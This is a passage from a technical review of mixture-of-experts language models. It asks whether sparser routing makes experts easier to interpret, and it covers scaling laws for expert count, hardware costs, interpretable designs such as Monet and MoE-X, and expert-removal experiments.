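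Olson and colleagues also studied what DeepSeek-R1's experts handle as the model reasons about simulated science experiments. One SAE latent was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which they interpret as a pattern of doubt and double-checking. The model most often sent these tokens to a small subset of its experts, but the researchers did not examine what else those experts do.

### Will sparser models be easier to read?

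Herbst and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1. They expect their findings to apply to it because it routes about as sparsely as the models they tested. They also suggest that, if their trend continues, the next generation of models may be transparent by design.

Several large open models are in fact sparser than any they tested. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, lists these configurations:

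| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts running | Active-expert ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 8 of 128 | 0.063 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4 of 128 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 0.031 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 8 of 384 | 0.021 |

Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to a trillion parameters, runs 8 of 256 experts plus one that is always active, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). LongCat-2.0 (2026), the newest model in Li's survey, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses between 33 and 56 billion of them, depending on the token.

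The lowest ratio that Herbst and colleagues tested was about 0.06. DeepSeek-V3's is half that and Kimi K2's is a third, so applying the trend to them means going well beyond the data. The trend itself rests on six models, which also differ in other ways:

| Model | Active-expert ratio | Neurons per expert | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.25 | 14,336 | 32 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 16 |
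| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 2,880 | 24 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.09 | 1,536 | 28 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.06 | 1,536 | 47 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 768 | 48 |

Mixtral is the only model with a ratio above 0.125. It also has by far the largest experts, and the researchers compressed its weights to 8 bits to run it. The two sparsest models also have the most layers, so they have more candidates for the best probe. For labels of whole experts, the trend comes from only three models. Training data and load balancing differ too, so the ratio could explain much of the trend or very little.

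The ratio also leaves out expert size, which matters because a larger expert has room for more roles. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B both run 8 of 128 experts, but each expert has 1,408 neurons in GLM-4.5-Air and 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Some evidence suggests that expert-level interpretability does not improve steadily. The "standing committee" of heavily used experts that Wang and colleagues identified received up to 67 percent of a layer's router weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with at most 44 percent in OLMoE, although Qwen3 routes more sparsely. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* used SAEs to measure experts' semantic specialization and found that it did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improved.

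Current ratios also appear far from what single-concept experts would require. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo and colleagues found that each of the 128 experts dominated about 9,000 SAE latents on average. If 384 experts divided the same latents, each would still have about 3,000. Many of those latents may be closely related, so an expert with 3,000 of them could still have a describable theme, but it would not represent a single concept.

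A better test would compare models that differ only in their number of experts. Researchers who study scaling already train hundreds of such models, so they could measure interpretability in those models with little extra work.

### How many experts are worth having?

Developers usually choose the number of experts to get the lowest loss for their budget. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, measured the benefit of making experts smaller. They began with experts the size of a dense feed-forward layer, split each one into $G$ pieces, and ran $G$ pieces per token, so total and active parameters stayed the same. If the experts together have $E$ times as many weights as a dense layer, the layer has $G \times E$ experts. From more than 100 training runs with $E = 64$ and $G$ between 1 and 16, they derived

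$$L = \frac{a + g\,G^{-\gamma}}{N^{\alpha}} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $G$ is the number of pieces each expert is split into, and the other letters are fitted constants. Only the term $g\,G^{-\gamma}$ depends on the size of the experts. The fitted value of $\gamma$ is 0.58, and $16^{-0.58} \approx 0.20$, so splitting each expert into 16 pieces achieves about 80 percent of the improvement that infinitely fine experts would bring. Splitting each into 64 achieves about 91 percent.

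More pieces also require a larger router. In a model with a residual stream of 256 numbers, $G = 64$ gives 4,096 experts, and the router needs $4{,}096 \times 256 \approx 1.05$ million weights. This is twice the number of weights in the experts that run on a token, and performance declined at that setting. Krajewski and colleagues found that, after including the computation used for routing, 512 experts were best for a model with 100 million active parameters and 4,096 for one with a trillion. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond their largest model, which had 3.7 billion parameters in total.

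Product keys would make routing cheaper, but they would not change the diminishing returns. Later studies also found lower optimal numbers. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), loss first fell and then rose as the number of experts increased from 64 to 512, with total parameters and computation fixed. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports how far the loss was above the best result at two model sizes:

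| Experts | Running per token | 8-layer model | 18-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 0.70% | 1.04% |
| 128 | 8 | 0.48% | 0 |
| 256 | 16 | 0 | 0.29% |
| 512 | 32 | 0.21% | 0.58% |

All these comparisons split a fixed number of weights into smaller experts. Adding experts of the same size instead increases the total parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that Krajewski and colleagues' formula has no separate variable for active parameters, so it can't show the effect of changing the ratio of total to active parameters. Li, Rothermel and Kudugunta (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, varied both in more than 2,000 training runs. Adding experts kept helping even when the total expert parameters were 128 times the active ones. The best expert size depended on the active parameters and hardly at all on the total.

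This last result implies that a developer who adds total parameters while keeping active parameters fixed should add more experts rather than make them smaller. Each expert would keep roughly the same number of neurons but receive a smaller share of the tokens. Competition for lower loss therefore favors sparser routing but gives developers no reason to shrink experts to a single neuron.

### Hardware sets a limit

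Sparser models need more memory and use GPUs less efficiently. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) derives a scaling law from training runs of models with up to 79 billion parameters, then combines it with a model of training speed. For a fixed amount of arithmetic, the sparsest models in the range studied had the lowest predicted loss. But on 512 GPUs, the sparsest configuration took 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one. The finest experts took 2.66 times as long per operation as the coarsest, while the observed gains from finer experts leveled off by a granularity of $G = 8$.

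The best model for a real cluster was less sparse than arithmetic alone suggested. With 32 GPUs for five days, its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's, because the cluster could train the less sparse model on more tokens.

Much of the slowdown comes from giving each expert too little work at a time. If each token in a batch of $T$ tokens uses $k$ of $N$ experts, an expert receives $Tk/N$ tokens on average. With 4,096 tokens and 8 of 256 experts running per token, each expert processes an average of 128 tokens each time the GPU loads its weights. In a PEER layer that runs 128 of 1,048,576 experts per token, the average is half a token. Li cites weight loading, small matrix multiplications and retrieval overhead as reasons million-expert layers have seen little industrial use.

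Developers have some freedom in choosing the ratio of total to active parameters. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), which uses 8 of 288 experts in line with current large models, finds that loss changes little near the best ratio. A developer could therefore choose a slightly sparser model for interpretability with almost no drop in performance, but the finding does not justify a thousandfold increase in the number of experts.

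### What would readable designs give up?

Monet has 262,144 experts per layer, 64 times the number recommended under Krajewski and colleagues' formula even for a model with a trillion active parameters. Monet stores these experts compactly, and its accuracy was less than two percentage points below that of dense models, but its routing saves no computation. A Monet model with as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would use nearly all 671 billion for every token, about 18 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. To match DeepSeek-V3's computation, a Monet model could have only about 37 billion parameters in total.

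PEER, by contrast, does little arithmetic per token but needs a lot of memory, and it trains slowly without specialized software.

Mixture of Wide Experts needs one expert for each dimension of the residual stream. At GLM-4.5-Air's width, that would be 4,096 experts per layer, which is within the range that Krajewski and colleagues consider useful. The main drawback is performance, since in small models it lost most of an ordinary MoE's improvement over a dense model.

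MoE-X seems the easiest of these designs to scale. Most of its gain in interpretability came from replacing the activation function with ReLU, which had little effect on perplexity. MoE-X has only eight experts per layer, but a developer could make the same change in a model with 256 or 384 experts. Large models generally use other activation functions, though, and all six MoE models that Herbst and colleagues probed use SwiGLU or a variant of it. The published MoE-X language models are only about the size of GPT-2, so ReLU's effect on the performance of a much larger model trained for longer is unknown.

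### Removing experts from large models

Researchers can test whether experts matter by deleting them from ordinary models, without retraining. To make large MoE models smaller, Lasby and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, scored each expert by averaging the size of its weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, over the tokens it receives. Herbst and colleagues use the same quantity to find an expert's strongest examples. Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2 wrote code almost as well after the lowest-scoring half of their experts was removed.

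The deleted experts may specialize in other subjects, or they may duplicate the remaining ones. To find out, researchers would need to test the smaller model on other subjects. Its performance on history or poetry should collapse if the deleted experts handled those subjects, but hardly change if they were redundant. Researchers could also repeat the procedure for another subject and see whether a different half of the experts survives. A result on code alone cannot show that the surviving experts specialize in code, because some may be necessary for every kind of text.

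The Arabic experts in Command A+ are important for Arabic, but they also contribute to English. When Salomone and colleagues removed them, the loss on English rose about a quarter as much as the loss on Arabic.

The same reply applies whenever researchers infer an expert's role from a task that depends on it. Suppose an expert handles Arabic verbs and the names of chemical compounds. Removing it would damage the model's Arabic and leave its English, mathematics and code almost unchanged, so it would look like a pure Arabic expert unless one of the tests involved chemistry. This is a realistic concern because Lasy and colleagues found that, in smaller models, the features that best predict when an expert runs fall into about 11 clusters of meaning on average.

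A removal test can address this if researchers choose the comparison texts by what activates the expert rather than from a standard list of subjects. They could first use a method such as RouterInterp to list everything that seems to activate the expert, then remove the expert and measure the damage on each item separately. For the example expert, the list would include chemical names, so the test would reveal its second role. At Kimi K2's scale, this would require training SAEs on a trillion-parameter model and describing 384 experts in every MoE layer.
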